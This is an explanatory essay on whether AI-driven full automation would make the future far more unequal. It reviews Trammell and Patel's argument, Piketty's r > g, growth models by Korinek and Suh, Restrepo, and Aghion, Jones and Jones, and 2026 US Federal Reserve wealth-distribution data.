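# Will automation make the future much more unequal? The arguments and the evidence

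## What the question asks and how inequality is measured

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. Most households live mainly on pay for their work, while a much smaller number own most of the machines, buildings, land and firms that bring in the rest of a country's income. Many people therefore expect artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics to make societies far more unequal by moving income from workers to owners. That might not happen if machines take over a great deal of work without shrinking the share of income that workers receive, or if ownership spreads as the income from it grows.

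People who say automation will make the future much more unequal usually add that this will happen "by default", but they mean different things by the phrase. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, first works out what happens to inequality "absent policy" and then turns to the taxes that might contain it. This forecast is conditional, so someone could accept all of it and still expect a fairly equal future because they think governments will act. A reader who replied under the essay used "default" to mean the most likely outcome overall, and thought AI systems, not rich families, would end up with the capital. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, declined to make a forecast. He described one future in which AI widens inequality and another in which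 AI narrows it, depending partly on education and competition. The conditional sense is more useful because it separates the economics from the politics. In that sense, the default is what to expect if governments adopt no major new redistribution and keep roughly the taxes and benefits they have.

### Income, wealth and consumption

Income is what a household receives over a year from wages, assets and the state. Wealth, or net worth, is what it owns minus what it owes on a given day. Consumption is what it uses up. A young surgeon with student debts can have a high income and negative wealth, while a retired couple in a paid-off house can have a low income and substantial wealth. Consumption is hard to define for the very rich. In *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution*, Thomas Piketty (2016) notes that food and clothes are a tiny part of what large fortunes pay for, and asks whether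 a billionaire's political donations or trips in a corporate jet should count.

Economists summarize any of these distributions with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. One way to calculate it is to draw two households at random, find the gap between them, average that gap over all possible pairs, and divide by twice the mean:

G = (average gap between two households) ÷ (2 × mean)

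At an income Gini of 0.42, the incomes of two random households differ on average by 84% of the mean income. The highest income Gini on record for any country and year is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014, according to Trammell and Patel. Because very different distributions can have the same Gini, economists also report top shares, the fractions of all income or wealth that the richest 10%, 1% or 0.1% hold.

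Two other measures divide income by source instead of by household. The labor share is the fraction of national income that people receive for work, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of machines, buildings, land and firms. According to Trammell and Patel, the capital share in rich countries has historically moved between 20% and 40%.

### Workers and owners

Automation can affect the gap in pay among workers, the gap between people who live on wages and people who live on assets, and the gap among owners, such as between a family with a retirement account and the founder of a large company. Barr cites research in which AI helped less experienced workers most, which would narrow gaps in pay. The same speech describes a future in which a handful of AI firms dominate and investment returns go mainly to their owners. Both could happen at once, so one gap could narrow while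 another widens. Inequality can also rise a lot without income shifting toward capital. Piketty attributes most of the rise in top US income shares between 1980 and 2010 to pay, including the pay of top managers.

The gap between workers and owners is the one at the center of the claim about automation, and simple arithmetic shows how it works. Suppose the richest tenth of households earn 25% of all wages and 70% of all capital income. If L is the labor share, their share of total income is

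0.25 × L + 0.70 × (1 − L)

With a labor share of 0.6, the top tenth's share of income comes to 43%. It rises to 56.5% if the labor share falls to 0.3, and to 70% if there is no labor income left. Every ten points of national income that move from labor to capital add 4.5 points to the top tenth's share.

All of that rise comes from the difference between 25% and 70%. If the same households owned only 25% of the capital, their share of income would stay the same even if wages vanished. If every household owned an equal amount of capital, their share would then fall to 10%. As long as the distribution of ownership doesn't change, income can become only as unequal as ownership. For inequality to grow beyond that point, ownership has to become more concentrated, which happens if the richest households save more of their income or earn higher returns than everyone else. Trammell and Patel calculate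 that if everyone's wealth were a slice of one index fund, a capital share of 100% would raise the US income Gini coefficient from 0.42 to about 0.75, the figure they give for wealth.

### The United States in 2026

Those starting figures need checking, and for wealth the best record is the Distributional Financial Accounts, a quarterly US series that begins in 1989. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that its staff divide national totals for each kind of asset and debt among groups of households, using a detailed survey that runs every three years. They interpolate between surveys and project forward after the latest one, so the series is better evidence of how wealth is broadly distributed than of a half-point change from one quarter to the next.

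*The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) gives the shares for the second quarter of 2026. The last column is each group's share of wealth divided by its share of households.

| Group of households | Share of wealth | Average wealth, as a multiple of the national mean |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 15.0% | 150 |
| Rest of the top 1% | 17.5% | 19 |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | 4 |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | 0.7 |
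| Bottom 50% | 2.3% | 0.05 |

The top 1% hold 32.5% of wealth, the most since the series began. In 1990 they held 22.5%, according to CT Mirror (2026). The top tenth hold 68.9%, which is hard to reconcile with the 59% Barr gave, citing the same accounts a quarter earlier. The bottom half's share was 3.5% when the series began, reached 4.1% in 1992, and fell below 1% after the housing crash, because so much of that group's wealth was in mortgaged homes. The share has only partly recovered.

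If every household had exactly the average wealth of its group, the shares in the table would give a Gini coefficient of 0.75. Wealth varies within each group, so 0.75 is a minimum. Much of the inequality it omits is probably among the 40% of households just above the middle. A plausible Gini of 0.3 within that group would add about 0.035. With smaller additions from the other groups, a figure near 0.8 seems likely. Trammell and Patel originally cited 0.83, from a 2023 report by the bank UBS, and replaced it with 0.75 after the report went offline, but 0.83 may be at least as accurate.

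Stocks are even more concentrated. The top 1% held 50.9% of corporate equities and mutual fund shares in the second quarter of 2026, and the bottom half held 0.6%, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) put the bottom half's share at 1.1% one quarter earlier. Holdings rarely halve in three months, so a revision or reporting error is more likely than a real drop, but in either case the bottom half owns about 1% or less. The top 1% hold a smaller share of all financial assets, 36.5%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%* (2026).

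Trammell and Patel's Gini for stocks, "well over 0.9", is their own estimate from 2023 ownership shares, when the top 1% owned 54% and the next 9% owned 39%. Equal holdings within each group would give 0.90. That figure is a lower bound, because evening out holdings within a group can only lower the coefficient, although Trammell and Patel hesitate to call it one. The top 1%'s share is slightly lower in the 2026 data, but the distribution is much the same. Trammell and Patel write of public stocks, but the Federal Reserve's category of corporate equities also includes privately held corporations, according to its *Distributional Financial Accounts* page.

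Many households own no capital, so a shift of income toward capital would not enrich them. Trammell and Patel report that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or negative wealth, and that 42% had no stocks in 2022. The Fed's group totals cannot confirm the 25% figure, but they are consistent with it, since the poorest half of households holds 2.3% of the wealth.

The income figure of 0.42 is harder to confirm. Barr cites Census Bureau data for 2024 in which the highest-earning fifth of households received 52% of all income and the lowest fifth 3%. Those two shares alone imply a Gini of at least 0.39. If the three fifths in between received, say, 9%, 15% and 21%, the minimum would be 0.44. So 0.42 looks slightly low for household income as the Census Bureau counts it, though the coefficient depends on whether one counts households or people, and whether income is measured before or after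 tax. The gap between the Gini coefficients for income and wealth is much larger than these differences. Trammell and Patel, following Piketty, add that wealth has been more concentrated than income in every time and place on record.

Wealth also varies widely among owners. In *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, Osmonbekov (2026) calculates from the Fed's data that the average household in the top 0.1% is worth about $204 million. That is 7.7 times the average in the rest of the top 1%, up from 6.2 times at the end of 2019. The top 0.1% hold $16.2 trillion in stocks and mutual funds, about a quarter of the national total. The rest of the top 1% hold $16.7 trillion, spread over nine times as many households, and far more real estate. The economist Eric Zwick cautioned Osmonbekov that the Fed assumes every group holds the same mix of stocks, so its data can't show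 who owns the AI companies. The Fed also counts whoever is in the top 0.1% in a given quarter, and these are not always the same families. Zwick suspects that the recent split reflects current shocks more than any deep change in the economy.

### Piketty's thesis

Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the book behind much of the present debate, is about whether fortunes last. It draws on three centuries of data from more than 20 countries. In Trammell and Patel's summary, Piketty argues that the rich save more and earn higher returns, so without strong redistribution wealth concentrates from one generation to the next until a large war or other shock breaks up the fortunes. The book's best-known expression is r > g, where r is the yearly rate of return on capital and g is the growth rate of the economy.

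Piketty wrote in 2016 that r > g does not mean inequality must rise forever, as many readers had thought. If the return on capital (r) is 5% and growth (g) is 1%, an owner who reinvests a fifth of the income from capital sees the fortune grow by 1% a year, as fast as the economy, and can spend the rest. If every family owned the same amount and did this, wealth would stay equal even though r exceeded g indefinitely. Inequality has to come from other differences between families, such as how many heirs they have, how well their investments do, how much they earn from work and how much they like to save.

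A wider gap between r and g amplifies the effect of such shocks, because a family that gets ahead can stay ahead for longer while saving less. In Piketty's simulations, raising r − g from 2% to 3% increases the top 1% wealth share from about 20–30% to about 50–60%, which is roughly the difference between present-day Europe or the United States and Europe before the First World War. Inequality still settles at a finite level, because the shocks that create fortunes also destroy them. Piketty adds that r > g has little to do with differences in pay, and that institutions and political upheavals mattered greatly in the 20th century and probably will again.

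The phrase "increase indefinitely" in Trammell and Patel's summary is therefore stronger than Piketty's own position as of 2016, and fits their view of the future better. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when more capital made each worker more valuable and so held inequality in check, but will be right once machines can replace workers. They also suspect that AI could end the shocks that used to break up fortunes, by making the world stable enough and letting people control their heirs' wealth tightly enough.

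### Partial and full automation

Their forecast depends on how far automation goes. Under partial automation, machines do some tasks and people are still needed for others. The labor share can fall, but it can also hold steady or rise, because the work only people can do becomes scarce relative to what machines produce cheaply. How it moves depends on how easily firms can substitute capital for labor, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

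Full automation means that machines can do every task more cheaply than people can, except those for which buyers specifically want a human. Trammell and Patel define it in nearly the same way, as a state in which capital is abundant and every good and service either can be automated or has a close substitute that can. People might still work in such an economy, and Trammell and Patel allow that wages might be very high in absolute terms. But an extra machine would be useful without an extra worker to run it, so growth in capital would no longer raise wages the way it has in the past.

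All the automation economists have measured so far, from the steam engine to the chatbot, has been partial. The labor share stayed roughly level through a century of mechanization, which is good evidence that machines don't always enrich owners at workers' expense, but much weaker evidence about an economy that no longer needs workers. The definition of full automation also leaves an exception, because some buyers will want a human athlete or musician however good the machines become. The labor share in a fully automated economy depends on how much of their money these buyers spend that way, which nobody knows.

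## The argument that full automation makes inequality grow without limit

In their December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel argue that once machines can fully replace workers, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when that happens, or to their heirs. More exactly, it will belong to those among them who save the most and invest for the very long run. The argument has seven premises:

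1. Machines become gross substitutes for labor.
2. Accumulating capital then no longer lowers returns and raises wages enough to hold the owners' share of income in check.
3. The capital share rises toward 100%.
4. Ownership of capital is far more concentrated than wages.
5. Richer households go on saving more and earning higher returns than others.
6. Property rights last.
7. Governments adopt no major new redistribution.

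Without lasting differences in saving, returns or luck, inequality would rise once and then level off. The forecast also assumes that property rights last, that there is no new redistribution, and that the rich don't become far more generous than they have ever been.

### When more capital stops helping workers

At present, as the rich save and invest more, each extra machine earns less, because a third hammer adds little when a worker has two hands. Workers, meanwhile, earn more because they have better equipment. Trammell and Patel compare the owners of capital to a few people who own all the oases in a desert. One owner who digs a new oasis gets richer. But if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that they earn less in total than before, and the benefit goes to everyone who uses water.

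Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, s. If technology stays fixed, s is constant, and firms pay for capital and labor according to what the last unit of each adds to output, then

capital income ÷ labor income = c × (K/L)^((s − 1)/s)

where K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labor and c is a constant. When s is below 1 the exponent is negative, so more capital per worker lowers the capital share. At exactly 1 the exponent is zero and the share never moves. Above 1, more capital raises the share.

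Suppose capital starts with a third of all income, so the ratio of capital income to labor income is 1/2. If capital per worker then grows 16-fold, the ratio falls to 1/32 at s = 0.5, where the exponent is −1, and rises to 2 at s = 2, where the exponent is 1/2. The same assumptions also determine how wages and the return on each unit of capital change.

| Elasticity (s) | Capital share | Wage, as a multiple of its starting level | Return on capital, as a percentage of its starting level |
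|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.1 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 33% | 2.5 | 16% |
| 2 | 67% | 2.0 | 50% |

Wages at least double in every row, so a rising capital share doesn't by itself mean that workers get poorer. The rows differ most in the return on capital. At s = 0.5, owners have 16 times as much capital but earn much less from it in total. At s = 2, the return only halves, and in this example it never drops below a third of its starting level, however much capital there is. If that minimum return is high enough to cover wear and tear and still make saving worthwhile, owners can keep reinvesting indefinitely, in effect using robot factories to build more robot factories, while the number of workers stays the same.

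Trammell and Patel think s has been below 1 until now, as most estimates suggest. They also observe that inventors have mostly tried to save labor, which makes sense only if labor is what limits production, and that growth in the richest economies has been roughly steady for centuries. If capital could already multiply without workers, each improvement in technology would have let it multiply faster, and growth would have sped up.

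They expect a change because of what would happen to wages. If the labor share stays above some fixed level while the economy keeps growing, wages must keep growing too. If it is possible at any price to build a machine that does everything a worker does, wages will eventually exceed that price, and replacing the worker will become more profitable every year after that. This makes it very hard for a government to protect the labor share just by steering research toward technologies that help workers. The argument assumes that buyers treat the machine's output as a close substitute for the worker's.

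That assumption matters a great deal, and Trammell now puts the point more cautiously than in the essay. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell said that full automation could raise or lower the capital share. It could fall if people had so much of what machines make that they placed almost no value on having more, and spent most of their money on things they want a human to do. Trammell's central prediction is still that the capital share will rise, because machines will keep producing new kinds of goods for people to buy.

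### Why wages could rise while the labor share vanishes

The formula above holds technology fixed, but automation changes which tasks machines can do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this change. The paper uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can perform every task people can. The model ranks tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, so doing a lot more of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another.

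If F is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, their equations imply that, as long as workers are scarce,

capital income ÷ labor income = (F/(1 − F))^(1/s) × (K/L)^((s − 1)/s)

Here s measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Because s is below 1, growth in capital lowers the ratio while automation raises it, and the outcome depends on which happens faster. As F approaches 1, the first term grows without bound, so the capital share can rise a long way even if tasks remain strong complements. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) uses a different model, in which the capital share approaches 100% whether tasks are complements or substitutes. The rise comes mainly from automation spreading to new tasks if tasks are complements, and from capital growth if they are substitutes.

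Before automation is complete, Korinek and Suh's economy reaches a point where too few tasks remain to keep every worker busy. Some workers then have to do the same tasks as machines, and output becomes

Y = A × (K + L)

where A is what one unit of either capital or labor produces. An extra worker is now worth exactly as much as an extra unit of capital, so the wage equals A. The change can be abrupt. In one example, with ten times as much capital as labor and an s of 0.2, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Soon afterward they fall by about 85%.

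If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually reach it, and wages fall to A however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate a case in which this takes 20 years. Their starting values imply an initial wage of about 1.4, and A is 0.5, so workers lose almost two thirds of their pay. Wages then stay flat while the economy ends up growing by 18% a year and the labor share shrinks toward zero. If there is no limit, and enough hard tasks always remain, wages can rise forever. At some speeds of automation the labor share approaches 100%, because the work left to people becomes the bottleneck.

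Wages stay flat in the fully automated case because the model holds A fixed. When Korinek and Suh let AI automate research as well, A rises, and wages rise with it at an accelerating pace even though the labor share keeps falling. Scarce minerals or energy instead stall growth and leave wages even lower than in the fixed-A case. Korinek and Suh think both forces are likely to matter, but they don't combine them in one model.

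*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) also concludes that the labor share goes to zero. It assumes that computers and the machines they control can do any valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without bound. It separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or arts and crafts. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work expands or becomes enormously valuable, so employers eventually automate all of it. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount without its price soaring, and people may keep doing some of it.

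Supplementary work doesn't stop labor's share of income from falling, though. If a worker earned more than it cost to do the same job with computers, the employer would switch, so no wage can stay above that cost. Total labor income is therefore limited, while income from computing keeps growing. Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can make up even for the lack of a human touch, as with an AI therapist that is always available and knows the patient perfectly. The argument fails if this assumption is false for a large part of the economy.

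Restrepo also gives figures that indicate how far away the limit might be. He puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, all the world's computers at about 10^21 (based on a 2023 estimate), and the eventual capacity of the economy at perhaps 10^54. Eight billion brains would be a negligible part of that eventual capacity, but computing power would have to grow at least 80,000-fold from the 2023 estimate just to match them. By this rough measure, the labor share could stay high for some time after AI learned to do every job.

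Restrepo finds that average wages end up higher than they were before AGI, while Korinek and Suh's workers lose most of their pay. The results differ because only Korinek and Suh's workers depend on other people's capital from the start. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing resources, where workers need nobody else's capital. A group of them could always withdraw and carry on as before, so the market can't pay them less than they would make that way. Korinek and Suh's workers already use machines. With the starting values Korinek and Suh use, the yearly return on a unit of capital rises from about 0.16 to 0.5. Workers who tried to carry on as before would have to pay three times as much for their equipment, which is more than the value of everything they produce.

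However, neither model shows how unequal households would become. Korinek and Suh use a single representative household that does all the work and owns all the capital. Restrepo tracks what workers and computing resources earn but does not specify who owns those resources. The claim about inequality therefore also needs premises about ownership.

### The jump in inequality

If everyone's wealth were in one index fund, as in the earlier calculation, the US income Gini would stop rising at about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher, because rich and poor households own different kinds of capital. For the poorer half of Americans, about half of wealth is real estate, typically their own homes. A cheap house isn't used to build or run computers and robots, and very rich people won't want to buy it. The land under it usually isn't worth much by itself either. The median US house costs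 $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a home's value comes from the building or from being near other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less. Land could become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories start to fill the world, but Trammell and Patel think that may take a long time.

They expect company shares to gain more than houses, and AI start-ups to gain the most. Rich households own most of the shares and an even larger part of the private start-ups. So they think the income Gini might settle at "say, 0.95", even if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved at the same rate, earned the same return and suffered no shocks to their wealth. They don't derive this number, so it is best read as an illustration. The Gini would be 0.95 if 5% of households shared all income equally and the other 95% had none.

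### Why the gap would keep growing

A Gini coefficient can't go above 1, so inequality without limit means that the ratio of the richest households' wealth to an ordinary household's keeps rising. Compound growth is enough to cause this. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and both earn 10% a year. One saves 60% of its income and the other saves 50%, so their fortunes grow by 6% and 5% a year. After 100 years the first family is 2.6 times as rich as the second.

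Trammell and Patel think returns under full automation will probably be many times higher than 5%. If the return were 50% and the two families kept the same habits, their fortunes would grow by 30% and 25% a year. After 100 years the more patient family would be about 50 times as rich as the other, and after 200 years about 2,500 times.

The argument doesn't require the rich to keep saving a larger share of their income than the poor, as they have in the past. If some people persistently save more than others, for whatever reason, they will eventually be among the richest. Their lead is limited today because accumulating capital lowers its return and raises wages, and because a family with no capital can still work and save. Full automation would weaken both limits.

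Differences in returns would add to the divergence. Some investments have fixed costs that only the rich can easily cover, and many of the fastest-growing firms are private and closed to small investors. AI might narrow the gap in returns, for instance by making it easier to value private firms or pool small savings. Trammell and Patel doubt that it would close the gap completely, and they see no reason to expect the poor to earn higher returns than the rich.

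Luck could make wealth more unequal even if everyone had the same habits and opportunities. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), wealth concentrates through random growth, meaning that fortunes rise and fall by chance and the gains and losses compound. Suppose all households start with equal wealth and the same average growth rate, and luck moves each fortune up or down by about 10% in a typical year. If nothing counteracts the growing gaps, the Gini coefficient for wealth reaches about 0.52 after one century and 0.84 after four. This is why Trammell and Patel's estimate of a stable 0.95 assumes no shocks to anyone's wealth.

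People can also choose how much risk to take, and Trammell and Patel use the Kelly rule for this choice. The rule is a formula for how much of one's wealth to risk to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth, which in practice means its typical long-run growth. For a repeated bet that pays even money and wins 60% of the time, the rule is to stake 20% of one's wealth each time, which gives typical growth of about 2% per bet. Staking 10% gives 1.5%. Staking 40% has a higher average payoff, because a few people get very lucky, but the typical fortune slowly shrinks.

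If everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, people who follow something close to this rule almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth, given enough time. The proof doesn't establish whether that takes decades or millennia. Trammell and Patel conclude that anyone who isn't yet among the richest, but wants their heirs to own a noticeable share of the distant future, should take unusually large risks. Such a person will probably go bust, but has no other hope of catching up.

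### Why new founders would stop displacing old fortunes

Much economic growth comes from small new firms that expand very quickly, largely by taking customers from established ones. While such a firm is private, most of the gains go to its founders, early employees and private investors. This creates a lot of inequality within a generation, but it also limits how long old families can dominate, because investors need founders and have to let them keep part of the company. In Trammell and Patel's automated economy, the entrepreneurs are AI systems, which investors own and can leave to their children. Private investors would still profit, but no human founders would take a share and join them among the richest.

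Rudolf Laine made a similar argument in December 2024, with more emphasis on power than on income. Talent is hard to buy, because gifted people are rare, hard for outsiders to recognize and often more interested in their own goals than in a salary. Laine's example is Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin, which started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, but fell far behind. Unlike a human researcher, an outstanding AI researcher could be copied for everyone able to pay for the chips. Money would then buy results much more reliably, and people who start without it would lose their best chance of outcompeting the rich.

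Laine worries most about a static society in which governments and companies no longer need people and so have less reason to care about them. Laine worries less about poverty, and thinks governments could use wealth from AI to pay everyone a basic income. A society could therefore have little poverty even though almost nobody in it can change their position.

### Inheritance, trusts and the next generation

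Most people now build up wealth by saving from their wages, then spend it in retirement. Until then, their savings pay for equipment that makes younger workers more productive and so raises those workers' wages. If machines replace workers, one generation's savings will no longer raise the next generation's wages.

Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, modeled an early version of this problem. Each person in their model lives for two periods. The young do unskilled work, spend part of their wages and invest the rest in skills and machines, which provide their income in old age. Machines and unskilled workers together make an intermediate product, and skilled workers turn it into final goods. Better machines lower the unskilled wage if

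e(machines, unskilled) > e(intermediate product, skilled) ÷ θ

where e is the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs in brackets and θ is skilled labor's share of income.

In one worked example, machines are perfect substitutes for unskilled workers and suddenly become ten times as productive. The unskilled wage drops from 5.10 to 2.53. Only people who are already old gain, because they own the machines and the skills. The young earn less, so they save less, which leaves the next generation with fewer machines and fewer skills. Everyone born later is worse off than people were before the improvement.

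That result depends heavily on the assumptions. Nobody in the model leaves an inheritance, so the old spend their whole windfall. Sachs and Kotlikoff show that every generation can gain if the government takes part of the windfall and passes it on. In a follow-up paper, *Robots* (2015), Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda found that better robots are more likely to hurt the young and later generations when people save little and when buyers readily switch between goods that robots can make and goods they can't. In some versions of the model, small improvements in robots do harm but large ones eventually help.

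*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) uses a related model of workers and retirees, in which better AI raises wages unless the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI is well above standard estimates. Those estimates come from an economy that is only partly automated, so they are a good reason to doubt Sachs and Kotlikoff's result for current technology, but not for machines that can do a worker's entire job.

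Trammell and Patel also consider inheritance. Without wages, a young person's wealth would depend on how much their parents own per child and how much of it they pass on. The education, culture and genes that parents also pass on would no longer affect income, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. Unless parents passed on their wealth much earlier than they do today, people might be poor for most of their lives and then enormously rich in their last few decades.

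Rich families would know this, so Trammell and Patel expect them to put more effort into limiting what their heirs can do with the money. Trusts can already leave wealth to descendants without letting them spend it quickly, and AI trustees might be better than people at sticking to a fixed policy. Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. US law generally requires them to spend 5% of their assets each year, which would hardly slow the growth of a foundation earning 50%. But large families would divide their wealth among more heirs, so Trammell and Patel reject the common idea that groups with high birth rates will dominate the future.

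How much of this would happen depends on future generations. A trust set up to grow for 200 years needs courts and legislatures to keep enforcing it throughout, even though its wealth would by then be tempting to tax or seize. Many countries once had a stronger device, the fee tail, which kept an estate within a family by law, but most Western countries abolished it one to two centuries ago.

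## The argument that human work keeps a large share of income

Inherited fortunes and trusts would matter much less if people could still earn a large part of national income by working. Several economists think this is possible, even after machines take over most of what people do now. Some expect the remaining human tasks to become very valuable. Others doubt that capital can accumulate without limit, or expect rich societies to spend heavily on things they want other people to provide.

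### Bottlenecks and new tasks

Work that machines can't speed up tends to become more expensive as everything else gets cheaper. This is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, whose example in the 1960s was a string quartet. A quartet needs as many players and minutes to perform a piece as it did when the piece was written, but the players' pay has to keep up with pay in other jobs or they will leave. Suppose a household spends $50 a week on manufactured goods and $50 on child care. If machines cut the price of goods by 90% and the household keeps buying the same amount of each, it now spends $5 on goods and $50 on care, so care has risen from half of this spending to 91%.

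*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) builds this effect into a model of the whole economy. As in Korinek and Suh's model, tasks are complements, so automation raises capital's share of income and accumulating capital lowers it. If machines take over the same fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, the two forces can cancel out. At 5% a year, people would do less than 1% of all tasks after 90 years, but they could still receive a steady share of income because output couldn't grow without them.

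Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business since 1950, people have become no more productive at the tasks they do, while machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people. Their preliminary figures suggest that if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task they weren't already doing in 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the labor and capital used) up to 2023 would not have happened. So better machines soon stop helping much unless they also spread to new tasks. This supports the bottleneck argument, but it also shows how much there is to gain from removing bottlenecks.

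No industry has eliminated all human work. In the June 2026 discussion with Patel, Trammell pointed out that, counting the whole supply chain, capital receives only about 50% of the income from making computers and electronics in the United States.

Technology also creates work. Daron Acemoglu, who studies this with Pascual Restrepo, told Fortune (2019) that automation eliminated and technology introduced "almost identical" quantities of tasks in the 40 years after the Second World War. The labor share held steady in those years. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham considers the idea that work can subdivide indefinitely. For example, many people now do narrow versions of jobs that earlier societies would have called "scribe" or "philosopher" and counted as less than 1% of all tasks.

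New tasks keep wages up only while people do them better or more cheaply than machines. In the 20th century that advantage often lasted for decades, because engineers had to design a machine for each task. An AI system that can learn any job could do a new task as soon as someone thought of it.

People could even become the weak link. Patel suggested that firms will eventually organize production around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. Trammell agreed that a firm might then refuse to hire a person for the last tenth of a job, even at a low wage, because the person would slow down or spoil the other nine tenths. The bottleneck argument is therefore strong while machines still can't do some necessary tasks, but it gives little reason to expect human work to keep a large share of income once they can do them all.

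### How fast automation would have to go

Even if machines eventually take over every task, workers' share of income depends on the speed at which they do it. The Aghion, Jones and Jones model implies a threshold. Let a be the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and s the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below 1. When few human tasks are left, the labor share can hold steady only if capital per worker grows at a rate of

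a ÷ (1 − s)

If capital grows more slowly than that, automation wins and the capital share rises. But there is a limit to how fast capital can grow. With a constant number of workers and no further improvement in the machines themselves, capital can't grow faster than

(saving rate × M) − depreciation

where M is the yearly output of one unit of capital when nothing holds it back. So the labor share falls to zero only if

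a > (1 − s) × (saving rate × M − depreciation)

To illustrate the size of the threshold, suppose s is 0.5, the economy saves 25% of its income, and 5% of capital wears out each year. When a is 1%, setting M at 0.84 makes the model resemble the present, with 2% growth and a capital share of one third.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Automated over ten years | Long-run growth | Long-run capital share |
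|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 1% | 29% |
| 1% | 10% | 2% | 33% |
| 4% | 34% | 8% | 62% |
| 6% | 46% | 12% | 81% |
| 8% or more | 57% or more | 16% | 100% |

In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would take over about 4.6% of tasks within ten years. That is close to the top row of the table, so at that pace the capital share would not rise. Automation would have to be about 17 times as fast to reach the threshold. But AI has improved greatly since then, and many people now expect a pace nearer the bottom of the table. If AI automated half of the remaining tasks every decade, the capital share would settle at about 88%. If it automated 90% every decade, the share would approach 100%.

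Wages grow as fast as the economy in every row up to the threshold, and they can keep rising beyond it. At 10% a year, for instance, the labor share vanishes but wages still grow by about 12% a year. More saving raises the threshold, because it makes machines abundant and the remaining human work scarce. If the economy saved 35% of its income, the threshold would be about 12% instead of 8%. So as long as tasks are complements, saving by the rich helps protect the labor share.

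For the capital share to stay high, automation also has to keep up its pace. A burst of automation followed by a long slowdown would raise the capital share only for a while, because continued saving would then bring it back down. The long-run outcome depends on how quickly machines take over the last and hardest tasks, which is difficult to infer from the easy ones. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* describes a paper in which Trammell looks at sequences of tasks instead of single tasks, and finds that automation has little effect until machines can do most of a sequence, and then a large one. If many jobs are like this, a slow start is weak evidence of the eventual speed. And if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, as in one of Korinek and Suh's cases, machines can eventually do all of them and the threshold no longer protects anyone.

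### Whether capital can keep accumulating

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income a lot, perhaps from 30% to 70%, but doubts that it would approach 100%. Albrecht thinks a share that high would require one of two extreme conditions. Either capital and labor are perfect substitutes, leaving people with no comparative advantage in anything, or capital grows forever relative to labor. Albrecht calls a share near 100% a "knife-edge" outcome and reports that Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, reached much the same conclusion.

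In Korinek and Suh's model, once machines are perfect substitutes for workers, the labor share shrinks only because capital keeps growing. Most of Albrecht's case therefore depends on whether capital can keep growing.

People invest only if the return makes up for what they lose by waiting and for the value their machines lose each year. Albrecht puts impatience at about 3% a year. Depreciation could be 30% for advanced AI hardware, mostly because next year's model makes this year's obsolete. For capital to keep accumulating, the return before depreciation must then stay above 33% a year, however much capital already exists. If it falls to 33%, accumulation stops and capital's share of income stops rising.

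Suppose the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 2, capital receives a third of income, and each unit of capital earns 60% a year before depreciation. As capital accumulates, this return falls toward 20% but never reaches it. If capital depreciates by 30% a year and investors require 3% after depreciation, capital per worker stops growing when the return falls to 33%. By then it has grown about 9.5-fold, and capital's share of income settles at 61%. If depreciation is 10% instead, investors need a return of 13%. The return always stays above that, so capital per worker keeps growing and capital's share approaches 100%. Easy substitution can therefore leave workers with a substantial share of income or almost none, depending on how fast capital depreciates.

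The 30% depreciation figure probably makes accumulation look harder than it is. An obsolete chip is worth less to its owner, but it can still do the same calculations, and the owner's next dollar buys a better chip. Chips can keep becoming obsolete that fast only if machines keep improving that fast, which also raises what new investment can produce. If machines stopped improving, depreciation would fall toward the rate of ordinary wear, which Albrecht puts at perhaps 5%. Chips also haven't always lost value quickly. Patel noted in June 2026 that an H100, an AI chip Nvidia launched in 2022, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier.

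Albrecht also mentions a more basic limit, that production might always need land or some other input that people can't make more of. This could well stop machines from multiplying. It wouldn't necessarily help workers, because the income from scarce land would go to landowners, and it also counts as part of the capital share.

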